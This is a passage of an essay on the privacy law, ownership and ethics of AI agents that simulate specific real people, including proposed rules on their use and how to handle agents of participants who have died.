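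European data protection law is much broader because it covers any information about a person. In 2017 the EU's highest court decided in the *Nowak* case that a candidate's exam answers, and the examiner's comments on them, were the candidate's personal data. A prediction of how a named person would vote is very likely personal data too. That person could demand a copy, object to its use and, in many cases, have it erased. Predictions about a person's politics, religion or health also require their explicit consent or another justification from a short list.

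The right to correction works less well. To fix a wrong prediction about her politics, she would have to tell the company her real views, which would improve the agent she dislikes. A company might also reply that a guess labelled as a guess isn't inaccurate. The other rights don't apply to purely personal activity, which might include the man with his former wife's messages, and research has exemptions. People also can't use these rights if they don't know that an agent of them exists.

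Most Stanford participants can't rely on European law, since they are Americans dealing with an American university. California's privacy act covers inferences about a person's attitudes and preferences, and lets Californians ask a business to disclose them. But it doesn't bind universities, and its right to deletion covers only data that a business collected from the consumer, so a business may be able to keep its inferences.

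### Do agents add much to older methods?

One could argue that an agent that gets more than a quarter of General Social Survey (GSS) answers wrong is just a more expensive way to do what existing tools already do. Advertisers have profiled people for decades, and in 2015 Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported that a statistical model using Facebook likes judged people's personalities more accurately than their friends did. Fraudsters can often succeed with a cloned voice and an urgent story.

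That is probably correct for most scams and advertising. But a profile usually contains answers to questions its maker chose, while anyone with access to an agent can ask it something new. The agent can also hold a conversation, which makes it useful for practice.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues examined this use in *Mimetic Models* (2022), their term for AI that imitates how a specific person acts. They distinguish between the person imitated, the operator who runs the model and the people who interact with it, since each can gain or lose. A manager could rehearse a pay negotiation with an agent of an employee to find the lowest offer she might accept. She couldn't rehearse in the same way, and may never learn that he had. The Stanford agents' failure on economic games suggests that this wouldn't work very well yet. But Simile lists employees among the groups whose reactions it simulates,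 and employers have an obvious reason to want such rehearsals to work.

### Who should control an agent

Park compares an agent to genomic data and told Stanford HAI that the person it portrays should own and control it. The comparison suits an agent built from someone's interview. Park wants participants to be able to remove their agents from every use, which would let them act without first proving harm.

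Control is a more helpful idea than ownership, because participants could sell an agent they owned. A survey company could include the transfer in its standard terms, pay the participant $60, and then have a stronger claim to the agent than the participant does. It's also unclear how far ownership would extend. Biographers and relatives often predict what a person would say or how they would vote, and they shouldn't need permission to do so. A right to withdraw that participants can't sign away, together with limits on particular uses, would protect them better than a property right.

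Danaher and Nyholm offer a more detailed test in *The ethics of personalised digital duplicates* (2024). They consider a duplicate permissible if the person consents to its creation and continuing use, it does at least some good, the people dealing with it know what it is, its makers reduce the risks, and the situation doesn't require the real person. Expert Review fails the consent condition. The Stanford agents meet the conditions fairly well as long as researchers use them for group results, but an agent that replaced its participant at a medical appointment would fail the last one, however accurate it was.

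The test leaves a lot to judgement, and a company under pressure to grow will tend to judge in its own favour. The Stanford policy brief asks policymakers to consider "bright-line rules" for simulations of people, but proposes none. Three seem justified already: nobody should publish an agent's answer as its participant's own statement, let an agent pass as the person, or use its answers to decide whether that person gets a job, a loan or insurance. These rules would leave nearly all survey research alone. They also don't depend on how accurate agents become, which is useful because greater accuracy makes some misuses more tempting.

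A ban on building any agent of a real person without that person's permission is harder to draft. It would have to exempt novelists, satirists and people who privately ask a chatbot how their father might react to bad news. The law could sensibly start with businesses, which keep records and can ask for consent.

### After a participant dies

The dead can't withdraw consent or correct a quotation, and the law protects them unevenly. The GDPR doesn't cover them. New York's publicity right for the dead applies only to people who died after the law took effect in 2021, so it probably wouldn't help Carl Sagan's heirs.

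Relatives may also want a replica for good reasons. In May 2025 an Arizona court watched an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey, the victim of a road-rage shooting, in which his likeness forgave the man who had killed him. His sister, who knew him well, had written the words, and the video included a statement that it was AI-generated, but nobody could ask Pelkey whether he forgave his killer.

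*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes how replicas of dead people could comfort mourners and preserve what someone knew, but could also prolong grief, reveal secrets and enable fraud. (Meredith Ringel Morris also co-wrote the Stanford study.) The paper distinguishes replicas that people plan for themselves from those that others make after the death, and replicas that speak as the dead person from those that only speak about them. A replica that describes what Pelkey believed can express uncertainty much more naturally than one that says "I forgive you".

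For research agents, the simplest solution is to ask participants during the consent process what should happen to their agent when they die. If someone hasn't answered, the researchers should retire the agent once they learn of the death, because a person who agreed to take part in a study at 84 didn't necessarily agree to have an agent answer questions for decades afterwards.
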